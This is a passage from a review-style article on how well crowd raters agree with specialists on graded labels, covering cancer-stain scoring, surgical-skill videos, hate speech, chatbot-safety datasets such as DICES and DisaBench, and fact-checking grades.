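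For the 2,121 cores in which both the pathologist and the crowd found cancer, their Allred scores had a correlation of 0.90, but the crowd's scores were on average 1.09 points lower. Pathologists conventionally call a tumour receptor-positive if it scores above 2, and by that rule the crowd and the pathologist agreed on 90 per cent of tumours. In 200 of the 209 disagreements, the pathologist scored the tumour as positive and the crowd scored it as negative. The published distribution of scores implies that counting a crowd score of exactly 2 as positive would raise agreement to about 94 per cent, though a threshold chosen after seeing the scores may do less well on new tumours.

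The crowd therefore ranked the cores well on both steps but misplaced its cut points, calling cancer too readily and scoring the stain too low. The staining figures also somewhat overstate the crowd's performance because they exclude the 648 cores in which the crowd saw cancer and the pathologist did not. A project without a pathologist could not exclude those cores.

The team behind Cell Slider blamed its false alarms on inadequate instructions and on showing people only a small piece of each core. Their next website, Trailblazer, had a 10-to-15-minute tutorial and displayed the whole core under a grid. Participants marked each square as containing cancer or not. Lawson, Robinson-Vyas and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing for translational research*, found that individuals with only the basic tutorial had a sensitivity of 74 per cent and a specificity of 66 per cent. Practice with feedback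 raised sensitivity by about nine percentage points and lowered specificity by about eight, so it mainly made people more willing to call a square cancerous.

Participants' combined answers had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.95 for four pairings of cancer and stain. In three of the four, the crowd's majority answer agreed with the experts' consensus more closely than the experts agreed with one another. That comparison favours the crowd, because a consensus has less random error than one expert's answers and is therefore easier to match.

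Other participants scored the staining itself after 20 to 30 minutes of training. Their median H-scores correlated with the experts' at 0.91 for 21 lung-cancer images and 0.97 for 30 bladder-cancer images. The lung figure is less certain, with a confidence interval that goes down to 0.78. In both sets, using more than five to ten raters per image added little.

Neither project shows the steep drop in performance from detection to grading that Brady and colleagues found in retinal photographs. If anything, detecting the cancer was the harder step. Candido dos Reis and colleagues point out that recognising a cancer cell takes more skill than seeing whether a cell is stained, because cancer cells vary widely in appearance.

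### Does an extra grade make the crowd worse?

*Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (Irshad, Oh and colleagues, 2017) allows a more direct comparison of coarse and fine labels. A pathologist had graded 5,338 images from 1,853 breast-cancer patients as negative, low positive or positive for the oestrogen receptor. In one job, three online workers estimated the percentage of stained nuclei (the cells' dark centres) in each image. In another, three workers clicked on every stained and unstained nucleus they could find, and the researchers calculated the percentage from the clicks. The researchers also ran a commercial image-analysis program on the same images.

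| | Workers estimating | Workers counting | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with two grades | 83% | 87% | 81% |
| Agreement with three grades | 71% | 77% | 70% |
| Negative patients graded correctly | 151 of 452 | 235 of 452 | 113 of 452 |
| Low positive patients graded correctly | 47 of 222 | 50 of 222 | 37 of 222 |
| Positive patients graded correctly | 1,118 of 1,179 | 1,134 of 1,179 | 1,140 of 1,179 |

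Agreement falls by 10 to 12 points when a third grade is added, but this is weak evidence that crowds grade worse than they detect, because most of the patients were positive. Someone who answered "positive" every time would see a fall of the same size, from 76 per cent with two grades to 64 per cent with three. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, stays at 0.39 for the workers who estimated and falls from 0.58 to 0.52 for those who counted. Kappas for different numbers of grades are only roughly comparable, but these results don't suggest that the third grade was especially difficult.

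Only about a fifth of patients in the middle grade, low positive, received the right label, and most of the rest were labelled positive. But the workers who estimated the share of stained cells recognised only a third of the negative patients, so they were also failing at the yes-or-no distinction. Irshad and colleagues suggest that workers overlooked unstained cells, which have less contrast, and so overestimated the stained share. In Cell Slider, the error went the other way, so a correction worked out on one project could make another project's scores worse.

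In a pilot, three pathologists labelled 380 of the images, and they too agreed no better with two grades (kappa 0.43) than with four (0.50).

Counting improved the crowd's results, but it took workers about five minutes per image instead of half a minute. The counting job cost $2,280 and ran for 472 hours, compared with $282 and four hours for estimating.

### When the grade is a count or a colour

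Counting worked well in one small experiment. In *Preliminary results from a crowdsourcing experiment in immunohistochemistry* (2014), Della Mea, Maddalena and colleagues had ten workers click on the stained and unstained nuclei in each of 13 breast-cancer images. The median of the workers' percentages of stained nuclei had a correlation of 0.946 with a pathologist's count.

The paper gives the crowd's and the pathologist's percentages for every image, so we can also check whether the crowd got the level right. On average the two differ by 4.4 percentage points. The largest difference was on an image that the pathologist put at 58 per cent and the crowd at 45. Thirteen images and one pathologist are limited evidence, but the crowd came close to the pathologist's values as well as their order.

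Results are much less uniform when workers estimate by eye. In Reverse the Odds, a smartphone game, players scored cores of bladder cancer stained for various proteins, or markers. Smittenaar, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *Harnessing citizen science through mobile phone technology to screen for immunohistochemical biomarkers*, compared the players' average scores with those of experts for 11 sets of stained cores. Agreement on the share of stained cells ranged from 0.17 to 0.87, and agreement on intensity from 0.19 to 0.87. Five of the markers give an idea of the spread:

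| Marker | Share of cells stained (correlation) | Intensity (weighted kappa) | H-score (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK20 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| p21 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| RAD50 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Ki67 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| TIP60 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The columns use different measures, so a correlation in one can't be compared with a kappa in another. Within each column, agreement ranged from close to almost none, even though the game and the kind of player were the same. More players would not have closed the gap. For p21, increasing the ratings per core from 80 to 1,000 raised the H-score correlation only from 0.85 to 0.89.

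Colour alone may not be enough to grade staining. TIP60, for example, stains unevenly, can leave a faint tint in cells that should count as negative, and sometimes colours the background, so players have to know which colour to ignore. Experts also rated this stain as difficult. The Ki67 result is more puzzling, because players judged the share of stained cells well but the intensity very poorly. The cores may have differed little in intensity, which would lower kappa.

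The H-score hides some of these failures. For RAD50, the correlation between players' and experts' H-scores was 0.81, but the correlation between their estimates of the share of cells stained was only 0.39. The same could happen with any severity score that multiplies or adds several judgements, so a good result for the total doesn't guarantee that people can judge the parts.

Raters seem to do well on graded tasks that only require counting things or matching a colour, provided they can tell which things to count and which colour is meaningful. Irshad and colleagues' workers had a very simple scale, the percentage of dots that were brown, but still made errors because the blue dots were hard to see.

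### How crowds score surgeons

Surgical skill is rated on an ordered scale, but the ratings don't measure harm. A surgeon who handles tissue roughly may get a low score without having injured anyone. The research is still relevant because lay people used a scale that normally takes training, and because the results include both striking successes and clear failures.

The raters watch a video of an operation or exercise and score several aspects of it from 1 to 5. On the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS), the usual five aspects are depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, force and control of the robot, so totals range from 5 to 25. GOALS is a similar scale for conventional keyhole surgery. The scores come with written descriptions, which are meant to let a rater use the scale without knowing the operation.

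Chen and White's *Crowd-Sourcing Assessment of Technical Skills (C-SATS)* describes an early comparison in which surgeons gave a video a mean score of 12.11 and Mechanical Turk workers gave it 12.21. The close scores were encouraging, but a match on one video can't show that a crowd can tell a good performance from a bad one.

Two studies published soon afterwards gave better evidence. Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills*, filmed 12 surgeons of varying experience as they used a robot to close a live pig's bladder. Seven expert surgeons and 50 Mechanical Turk workers scored each video, and the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.95. The workers, paid 75 cents per survey, finished in less than five hours, while the surgeons took 14 days. In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill* (White, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015), 49 surgeons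 performed two robotic exercises in a laboratory. Agreement between crowd and experts, measured by Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency that is 1 when scores rise and fall together perfectly), was 0.84 for one exercise and 0.92 for the other.

The systematic review *Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022) covered 32 studies and found generally moderate to very strong correlations between crowd and expert assessments, with Pearson coefficients from 0.7 to 0.95. Six of the studies found a questionable correlation or no significant one. The review concluded that crowds can give accurate feedback on exercises, simulations and live operations.

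### Operations on which crowds did poorly

Three of the review's four authors then took part in a study that went against its conclusion. *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) used 45 simulator recordings of 15 surgeons, each performing three parts of a prostate removal. Five were novices at robotic surgery, five were experienced with the robot but not with this operation, and five performed the operation regularly. Two experienced surgeons scored all 45 videos, and 149 Danish volunteers with a median age of 65 scored ten each.

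Inter-rater reliability was 0.29 for the volunteers and 0.61 for the surgeons. Averaging the volunteers' scores helped little, although the study of fact-checking by Roitero and colleagues showed that a crowd's average can be good even when individuals agree poorly. The volunteers' scores separated novices from experienced surgeons in only one of the three parts of the operation, the dissection of the nerves. The surgeons' scores separated these two groups overall but did not reliably distinguish the middle group from either.

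Because the volunteers' ratings were so unreliable, the researchers tested them separately for each of the three parts of the operation. They tested the surgeons' ratings on the total for all three parts, in which random errors partly cancel. The volunteers' published averages add up to 47.5 for novices, 48.3 for the middle group and 51.7 for experienced surgeons, which is the right order. With only five surgeons in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real but modest ability to rank them.

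After each video, the volunteers also answered yes or no to whether they would trust the doctor to perform robot-assisted surgery on them. They said yes to 49 per cent of the novices' videos, 52 per cent of the middle group's and 52 per cent of the experienced surgeons'. So they failed to tell skill levels apart with a yes-or-no question, as they had with a rating scale.

The crowd had even more trouble grading skill in an operation to remove part of the oesophagus. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (2023), Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues cut recordings of eight operations into 64 clips. At least 30 Mechanical Turk workers and two specialists scored each clip on four GOALS aspects, for a total between 4 and 20. Both groups had a mean score of 14.34, but the crowd's averages for individual clips ranged only from 12.84 to 15.63, compared with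 7.50 to 19.50 for the specialists.

Averaging 30 ratings instead of two should produce some of that difference. But the crowd's scores barely rose and fell with the specialists' scores. They would have done so if the crowd had made the same judgements and only used a narrower range of the scale. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.18 for the clips and 0.42 for whole operations. Clips that specialists scored very high or very low tended to get average scores from the crowd, and when each group ranked the eight operations, they agreed only on which was worst.

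The specialists' scores are not an ideal reference here, because they did not correlate with the surgical team's experience either. Eight operations are also too few for firm conclusions. The specialists' scores are an even weaker reference in *Crowdsourced assessment of ureteroscopy with laser lithotripsy video feed does not correlate*, a study of kidney-stone surgery in which 487 crowd workers and five specialists reviewed 30 videos. The crowd's scores matched the specialists' only on stone retrieval, but the specialists' agreement with one another on the overall score was practically zero, so no crowd could have matched them on it.

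### Why similar performers are harder to rank

The strong early correlations and the later failures can both be true of equally accurate raters. A correlation depends on how large the raters' errors are compared with the real differences between the people they rate. Suppose a crowd's average score for each surgeon equals the surgeon's true skill plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If true skill has a standard deviation of *s* points, the correlation between score and skill is

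*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + 1)

The correlation would be 0.95 in a group that runs from beginners to masters, where *s* might be 3, but only 0.45 among trainees at the same stage, where *s* might be 0.5. The errors are the same size in both groups, but among the trainees they are larger than most of the differences the raters are trying to see.

Della Mea and colleagues' figures on tumour staining illustrate this. The crowd and the pathologist ranked all 13 images in nearly the same order. Among the five most heavily stained, which the pathologist put between 58 and 75 per cent, the rank correlation is only 0.30. Five images are too few to give a precise figure, but the correlation is lower because these images were closer together in staining, not because the workers had become worse at counting nuclei.

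The same thing seems to have happened in *Evaluating the evaluators* (Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 70 videos of robotic gallbladder removals and hernia repairs by 48 surgeons. They sent the videos for scoring to C-SATS, a company that grew out of the crowd-rating research. Its reviewers were not surgical experts, but they were not quite a lay crowd either, because the company had trained them.

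| Correlation of GEARS score with number of past operations | Gallbladder removal | Hernia repair |
|---|---|---|
| All surgeons | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Surgeons with fewer than 50 past operations | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The correlations are statistically significant across all surgeons but not among those with fewer than 50 operations. Trainees and practising surgeons had almost identical mean scores, 20.21 and 20.25 for gallbladder removal and 20.45 and 20.46 for hernia repair. The ratings were least informative for trainees, although a test of competence would be most useful for that group. Laverty and colleagues attribute the overall correlation to surgeons with long experience and note that the scores varied so little that it would be hard to choose a passing mark.

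No expert surgeons scored these videos, so we don't know whether experts would have done better. The number of past operations is also an imperfect measure of skill. The study does show that non-experts' scores can correlate fairly well with surgeons' experience and still be useless for deciding between two surgeons of similar experience.

A severity dataset that runs from harmless to extreme is like a group that runs from beginners to masters. A crowd could achieve a high correlation on it by separating the two ends, even if it were close to guessing between mild and moderate. To detect this, researchers would have to report results for neighbouring grades separately, as Irshad and colleagues did.

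A narrow range may not be the whole explanation. Olsen and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared people too far apart in skill and relied on basic exercises, in which clumsiness is easy to see, while a real operation involves planning and dealing with complications. In one early study, also called *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills*, Deal, Lendvay and colleagues (2015) had crowd workers score seven surgical interns on three basic keyhole exercises. The interns were all at the same stage of training, yet the correlation between crowd and experts was 0.78. This suggests that a crowd can rank fairly similar people if the task is simple, although some of the correlation may come from differences between the three exercises.

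Lay people can also learn to judge something more specialised if they are told exactly what to look for. Before cutting anything in a gallbladder removal, a surgeon should expose the area until it is clear which duct and artery lead to the gallbladder, a safeguard called the critical view of safety. In *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety* (Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues, 2017), crowd workers watched a tutorial on the criteria, then scored how completely surgeons had achieved this view. Their scores correlated at 0.89 with those of five experts across 40 videos, ten from each quarter of the range of technical skill.

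That selection guaranteed a wide range, which raises the correlation. But the workers applied a criterion that general dexterity scores do not cover. Both the crowd and the experts rated 16 of the videos as top technical performances, yet both gave those videos an average critical view score well below the passing mark.

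## Do crowds and specialists agree on toxic and unsafe content?

Recognising an insult or a threat takes no medical training, so crowds should be more reliable at judging toxic posts and unsafe chatbot replies than retinas or operations. The specialists here are mostly moderators, policy writers and researchers, and part of their expertise is knowing rules that their employer wrote. A crowd that disagrees with a retinal surgeon about an eye is probably wrong, but that is less clear when it disagrees with a company's policy team about a joke.

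### Hostile comments on TikTok

Crowds can match an expert closely on a yes-or-no label if the question is narrow. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties and asked online workers which ones expressed hostility towards immigrants. In a first pilot with a single overall question, the workers agreed little more than they would have by chance (kappa 0.175). The researchers then split the label into two yes-or-no questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

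With the two questions, alpha was 0.49 in a pilot of 200 comments and 0.43 in the main round, for the 950 comments that three people labelled. Workers agreed more on whether a comment was about immigrants (0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it was negative (0.43 to 0.49).

An expert then labelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the majority on 88.3 per cent of them, a kappa of 0.73. Where the crowd was unanimous, agreement rose to 96.3 per cent. The expert also agreed with individual workers (average kappa 0.65) more than the workers agreed with one another (0.47). This would be expected if each worker's answer were a noisy version of the expert's judgement.

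With one expert and 120 comments, the true rate of agreement could be from about 81 to 93 per cent. The crowd was also small and selected by a qualification test, which six of eight recruits passed, and the expert answered the same two questions as the crowd. So the result shows that screened workers can apply a written definition much as an expert does. They might have judged some comments differently if the researchers had let them choose their own definition.

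### Conversations that only the experts called unsafe

Agreement was much lower on a broader question. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) published 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They had 123 American raters of varied age and ethnicity each judge the chatbot's last reply in every conversation, using 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy. They later dropped 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104. A trust-and-safety expert, someone who typically writes the guidelines for safety raters and oversees evaluations, also labelled each conversation safe or unsafe.

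Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared the crowd's majority with the experts:

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

They disagreed on 119 conversations, or 34 per cent. Measured against the experts' labels, the crowd's specificity was 92 per cent but its sensitivity only 40 per cent, so a hundred-odd people voting together missed most of what the experts considered unsafe. Kappa, calculated from the table, is 0.32. For individual raters compared with the experts, Wang and colleagues report 0.20. (One sentence in their paper describes the 4 per cent the wrong way round, but the table fits their statement that the experts called half the conversations unsafe.)

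The crowd's errors were mostly misses partly because half the conversations were unsafe. If the same error rates held for 10,000 conversations of which 2 per cent were unsafe, the crowd would miss 120 unsafe conversations and wrongly flag 784 safe ones. Ordinary use would probably produce fewer false alarms, because even the safe conversations in DICES came from people who were trying to provoke the chatbot.

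The crowd may have reserved "unsafe" for worse conversations than the experts did, but this can't explain all of their disagreement, because the match between them varied too much by subject. The correlation between the crowd's average answer and the expert label was about 0.96 for violent or gory conversations and 0.25 for personal insults, although some subjects had few conversations. For sexist conversations, the kappa between individual raters and experts was 0.08. If the crowd had ranked the conversations much as the experts did and differed only in its cut point, counting a conversation as unsafe on fewer votes would fix most of the errors, as a different threshold did for the cancer cells in Cell Slider.

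The share of raters who answered "unsafe" also varied relatively little across sexist conversations. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the raters consistently disagreed with the experts and were not confused. If so, adding raters or lowering the threshold would not help much, because the votes contain little information about which conversations the experts would flag.

The two groups also differed in the reasons they gave. Experts cited bias about inherited traits such as race about twice as often as the crowd (24.6 against 11.6 per cent), and bias about gender or sexuality about four times as often (11.5 against 2.8 per cent). The crowd more often objected to harmful advice and to replies in which the chatbot tolerated abuse directed at it. Agreement (kappa) was highest for political affiliation, at 0.40, and lowest for breaches of specific policies, at 0.13. Both groups reported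 policy breaches at similar rates but tended to report them in different conversations.

### Different knowledge or wrong answers?

In one conversation, a user wishes the chatbot a happy Fourth of July and talks about setting off fireworks. The experts labelled it unsafe because it discusses regulated goods. An ordinary reader would be unlikely to guess that this rule exists, and American firework laws differ from state to state. In another, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully plays along. The experts labelled this unsafe too, as did 71 per cent of Black raters, 70 per cent of Latine raters, 59 per cent of Asian raters and 44 per cent of White raters.

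Wang and colleagues argue that experts and crowds have different expertise, rather than one simply having less. Experts know an institution's policies and how to turn them into instructions for a model, while members of a varied crowd know from their own lives what hurts people like them. As a precedent, they cite research in which community members noticed signs of gang activity in Twitter images that trained social-work students had missed.

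This argument is good for labels meant to record whether people would feel harmed, but poor for labels meant to enforce a policy. If a company has decided that its chatbot must not chat about regulated goods, a dataset that marks the fireworks conversation as safe trains a filter to allow what the rule forbids, even if the crowd's opinion of fireworks is sensible. Wang and colleagues accept part of this, distinguishing tasks that ask for people's opinions from tasks that ask people to apply a definition, and they consider definitions better suited to legal and policy rules. They add that some of a policy's context may be sensitive or hard to convey to outside workers, which limits how far written instructions can close the gap.

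It is also unclear how reliable the expert labels are, because each conversation has only one and the dataset doesn't describe the experts' backgrounds. A second expert might have agreed with the crowd on some of the 119 disputed conversations.

DICES is three years old and its conversations are at most five turns long, so it provides little evidence about the long exchanges people have with current chatbots. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced the successor to DICES, DIVE, which is a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images.

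In DICES, in-house experts also graded the severity of each conversation as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme. The crowd's safe-or-unsafe answers matched the experts' better for benign and extreme conversations than for those in between, but even for benign and extreme ones the correlations were only moderate. In one extreme conversation, where the user insults immigrants, 43 per cent of raters answered "safe" and 49 per cent "unsafe". The raters may still have recognised the severity, since they judged only the chatbot's last reply, a bland remark about translation, while the experts graded the whole conversation. Because the crowd didn't grade severity, DICES can't show whether the crowd's grades would have matched the experts'.

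### Do annotators agree less on severity than on harm?

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) collected category labels, grades and yes-or-no labels in one project. The researchers wrote 175 prompts to test how language models treat disabled people, from a question about how a blind person can cook an egg to a request for reasons why visually impaired people should not vote. Four annotators with lived experience of disability and expertise in areas such as accessibility and AI safety testing rated every prompt. Three language models then answered the prompts, and two annotators judged each of the 525 responses.

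| Question | Possible answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which disability does the prompt concern? | Categories | Alpha 0.86 |
| How harmful is the prompt? | 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.63 |
| How severe is the prompt, on three separate aspects? | Mild, moderate, severe | Alpha 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Is the response harmful? | Yes or no | Kappa 0.31 |

The three aspects of severity were how urgently someone must respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person. Annotators agreed less on these than on how harmful a prompt was, which seems to support the idea that severity is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to ordered scales being difficult to calibrate. But the harmfulness rating also uses an ordered scale, and a longer one, so this can't be the full explanation. Another reason may be that legal consequences, for instance, are hard for non-lawyers to judge.

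Agreement was lowest on the yes-or-no label, partly because harmful responses were fairly rare, which tends to lower kappa. The two annotators gave the same answer for 73 per cent of responses, and the published counts imply that they would have agreed on about 61 per cent by chance. Because the responses were different material from the prompts, the figures don't show that the same people found a yes-or-no question harder than a grade, but they do show that informed people can disagree even when a label has only two options. Kappa was 0.09 for responses that might express pity and 0.18 for responses that might ignore a disability where it matters. A fifth person settled the 143 disputes, calling 57 of the responses harmful and 86 safe.

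The annotators differed mainly in how harmful they rated the prompts overall, with median ratings ranging from 2 to 4. They ranked the twelve categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. A correlation this high is easier to reach for categories than for single prompts, because each category's average covers at least ten prompts and much of the disagreement about individual prompts cancels out. Kim and colleagues also found that each annotator gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disability, which is hard to reconcile with such similar rankings.

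These figures all measure agreement among the annotators, who were closer to specialists than to a crowd, so they can't show how well untrained people match specialists. The same is true of two other datasets from 2026.

For the AIMS dataset (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026, *Paved with True Intents*), six university students labelled 1,275 prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier to categorise. The students chose among "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful". When two students disagreed, they had usually picked neighbouring options.

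That is less reassuring than it sounds, because half of the possible disagreements on a four-point scale are between neighbouring options anyway. One of these, between the two "uncertain" options, is also a disagreement about whether the prompt is safe or harmful. The students must have disagreed about that fairly often, because kappa was only 0.55 after Ferrao and colleagues merged the four options into two. The merged labels also contradicted the source dataset's labels for 27.5 per cent of prompts. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones would presumably be higher.

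The AIMS scale doesn't measure severity in the usual sense, because it mixes how harmful a prompt is with how sure the annotator feels. For example, one prompt labelled "completely harmful" asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back. The annotator presumably chose that label because they were sure that insulting people is harmful, not because they thought the request was among the worst possible.

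In *T-IMPACT*, Singh, Yadav and Singh (2026) did grade severity, but of changes in meaning rather than harm. They altered news photographs and captions and rated each edit by how much it changes the likely interpretation of the post. Adding glasses to a construction worker counts as low severity, and removing the worker counts as high. Three raters judged 500 altered items. Their exact agreement was 17.2 per cent and their adjacent agreement was 46.5 per cent.

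Singh and colleagues conclude that raters often agree on the broad level of impact and differ between neighbouring grades, but their figures show less agreement than that. Raters were more than one grade apart in 36 per cent of cases if "adjacent" excludes exact matches, and in more than half if it includes them. The kappa between each rater and the others was only 0.38, even with quadratic weights.

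### What makes one online harm worse than another?

People may disagree about severity because they consider different factors or because they give the same factors different weight. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, interviewed 40 experts, mostly in content moderation and policy, and 12 ordinary social-media users. Participants sorted cards describing 20 kinds of prohibited content, such as hate speech or graphic violence, from most to least severe and explained their choices as they went.

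Both groups reasoned in much the same terms. They considered whether someone intended the harm, whether the people affected had a choice, how many people it reached, how urgent it was and how vulnerable the victims were. They also considered whose point of view to take and their own experiences, and some considered whether the harm happened in public or in private. The ordinary users, whom the researchers interviewed last, raised no new considerations. Legality mattered little to either group, including the participants with legal expertise.

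Ordinary users and industry experts disagreed most clearly about content that promotes self-injury or eating disorders, which users ranked as less severe on average. Some participants reasoned that a viewer can decide whether to act on such content, whereas the victim of an assault has no choice. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that experts may know more about how this content affects people, or that ordinary users may have less personal experience of it. They also say that some groups may be poorly suited to judging the severity of certain content.

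If they are right, this resembles the retinal photographs, where the most dangerous signs were not the most conspicuous. A post that praises extreme dieting can look mild next to a picture of a wound, but its severity depends on consequences most readers never see. The evidence is thin, however. Scheuerman and colleagues did not set out to measure differences in ranking, and some experts shared the users' view. All 12 users lived in North America, while about half the industry experts lived in South Asia, so the difference could be partly regional.

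Judgments of severity differ by country. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content. Participants stated how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, and the researchers averaged the two amounts into a severity score. Correlations between the countries' rankings varied from 0.63 to 0.89.

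The countries agreed most about the extremes. All of them ranked clickbait last or second to last, but they were far apart on marijuana sales, and the highest and lowest ranks differed by 45 places for both sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury. Agreement at the extremes is partly arithmetic, because something can only come last on average if nearly every country ranks it near the bottom. Still, disagreement about the middle is a practical problem for anyone trying to separate mild harm from moderate harm.

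The gap between harms in the survey also depended heavily on the response format. When American participants rated how upsetting each kind of content was on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", child exploitation imagery averaged 4.68 and clickbait 2.48, a ratio of 1.9. In the scores based on money, which had no upper limit, the ratio was almost 15. These scores rose roughly exponentially from the least to the most severe content, doubling about every 24 places in the American ranking.

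The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's amounts so that the lowest became zero, which inflates ratios. Setting the lowest point of the five-point scale to zero as well raises its ratio from 1.9 to about 2.5. That is still far below 15, so a scale with a fixed top does seem to compress the differences among the worst harms. A rater who has already given a cruel insult the top grade cannot grade a credible death threat any higher.

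The survey had no expert participants, so it can't show which country's ranking is closest to a specialist's. Jiang and colleagues warn that ordinary users may overlook harms that aren't obvious, such as those from prescription drug sales. Participants also rated kinds of content, not individual posts, and agreeing that threats are worse than spam is much easier than agreeing on how bad a particular threat is.

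### Grading how false a statement is

Fact-checking organisations publish graded verdicts, so researchers can compare a crowd's grades with those of professionals. The grades describe how false a statement is rather than how harmful it is, but both tasks require raters to judge degree.

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports the most favourable result for crowds. Three professional fact-checkers researched each of 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, while 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers rated articles for accuracy after reading only the headline and opening. The average rating of a small, politically balanced crowd correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings did with one another. According to MIT News, the method would cost about $0.90 per story.

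This is some evidence that crowds can produce graded labels. However, as in Trailblazer, the comparison favours the crowd, because the researchers compared it with the experts' average but compared each expert with individual colleagues. A correlation also can't show whether the crowd rated every article too generously.

Roitero and colleagues examined individual grades more closely. They used 120 statements by American politicians, 20 for each of the six grades that the website PolitiFact uses, from "pants on fire" to "true". For every pair of grades, they tested whether the crowd's average ratings differed, using two statistical tests on each of three rating scales.

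| Distance between the two PolitiFact grades | Tests that found a difference |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 of 30 |
| 2 steps | 1 of 24 |
| 3 steps | 4 of 18 |
| 4 steps | 5 of 12 |
| 5 steps | 4 of 6 |

Neighbouring grades were indistinguishable in every test, and workers gave "pants on fire" and "false" statements almost the same ratings. But when the researchers merged the six grades into a false half and a true half, the two halves differed clearly in every test. They conclude that the crowd can tell true statements from false ones with good accuracy but does worse on statements in between.

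The crowd's apparent ability to detect falsehood but not grade it may largely reflect the number of statements compared. Grades three steps apart rarely differed significantly with only 20 statements in each group, but the two halves, which are also three steps apart on average, differed in every test with 60 in each. Merging the grades therefore made a real difference easier to detect statistically, but didn't necessarily make the workers' ratings more accurate. With several hundred statements per grade, some neighbouring grades might also have differed significantly.

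The same workers did better on 60 statements by Australian politicians, which professionals had graded as negative, in between or positive, again with 20 statements per grade. Their ratings of neighbouring grades differed in 5 of 12 tests, and their ratings of negative and positive statements differed in every test. Familiarity with Australian politics can't explain this, because all the workers lived in the United States. The more likely reason is that a scale with only three grades puts neighbouring grades further apart.

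Finer scales also put some workers off. In the same experiment, 22 per cent of those who started with a 101-point scale failed the quality checks, compared with 12 per cent on a three-point scale. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) cites earlier research which found that workers prefer scales with fewer levels. In that research, workers' political background also strongly affected their judgements, which is a reason to balance a crowd politically, as Allen and colleagues did. Practice may help too, as *In Crowd Veritas* reports that workers' judgements improved over time in longer studies.

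Professional fact-checkers also have trouble judging degree. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact on statements by Donald Trump. The two organisations agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true but only moderately on how deceptive it was. A crowd that separates true from false better than it separates "false" from "barely true" therefore behaves much like the professionals, and lack of training may have little to do with its difficulty with the finer grades.

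### Few datasets have grades from both groups

Toxicity and safety research has almost no data comparable to the fact-checking data, because few datasets include grades for the same items from both untrained people and specialists. Graded labels alone are not scarce. One hate-speech scale combines crowd ratings using a Rasch model, which estimates how severe each comment is and how lenient each rater is. PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of chatbot answers, also includes severity levels.

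DIVE is a rare exception because it contains graded safety ratings of AI-generated images from both a demographically varied group of raters and raters who applied a policy. *Whose View of Safety?* reports that Black raters' judgements of bias were closer to the policy-based ones than those of other groups, a pattern similar to the one in the lynching conversation. But the researchers recorded no demographic information about the policy raters, so if the two groups grade an image differently, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from knowing the policy and how much from the raters' demographics.

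Experts have already graded the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES from benign to extreme. To compare crowds with experts, a new crowd could grade the same conversations on the same scale. The crowd would have to judge each conversation as a whole, as the experts did. A second group of experts would also have to repeat the grading to show how much specialists agree with each other.

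## Why do more raters not correct a wrong severity grade?

In the study of retinal photographs by Brady and colleagues, adding raters stopped helping at between seven and ten raters. By then the crowd detected disease almost perfectly but still graded its severity poorly. A simple model of how people assign grades can explain both results.

### From perceived severity to a grade

In this model, each rater perceives an item's severity with some error and compares the perceived value with a set of cut points to choose a grade. If the grades none, mild, moderate and severe have the values 0 to 3, the natural cut points are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so someone who perceives a severity of 1.8 answers "moderate". A scale with K grades has K − 1 cut points.

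Raters' errors have two parts. Bias is the difference between what raters perceive on average and the experts' grade. If raters perceive an item as 2 on average and experts grade it 3, the bias is −1. The other part is the scatter of individual raters around the group's average, which is measured by the variance.

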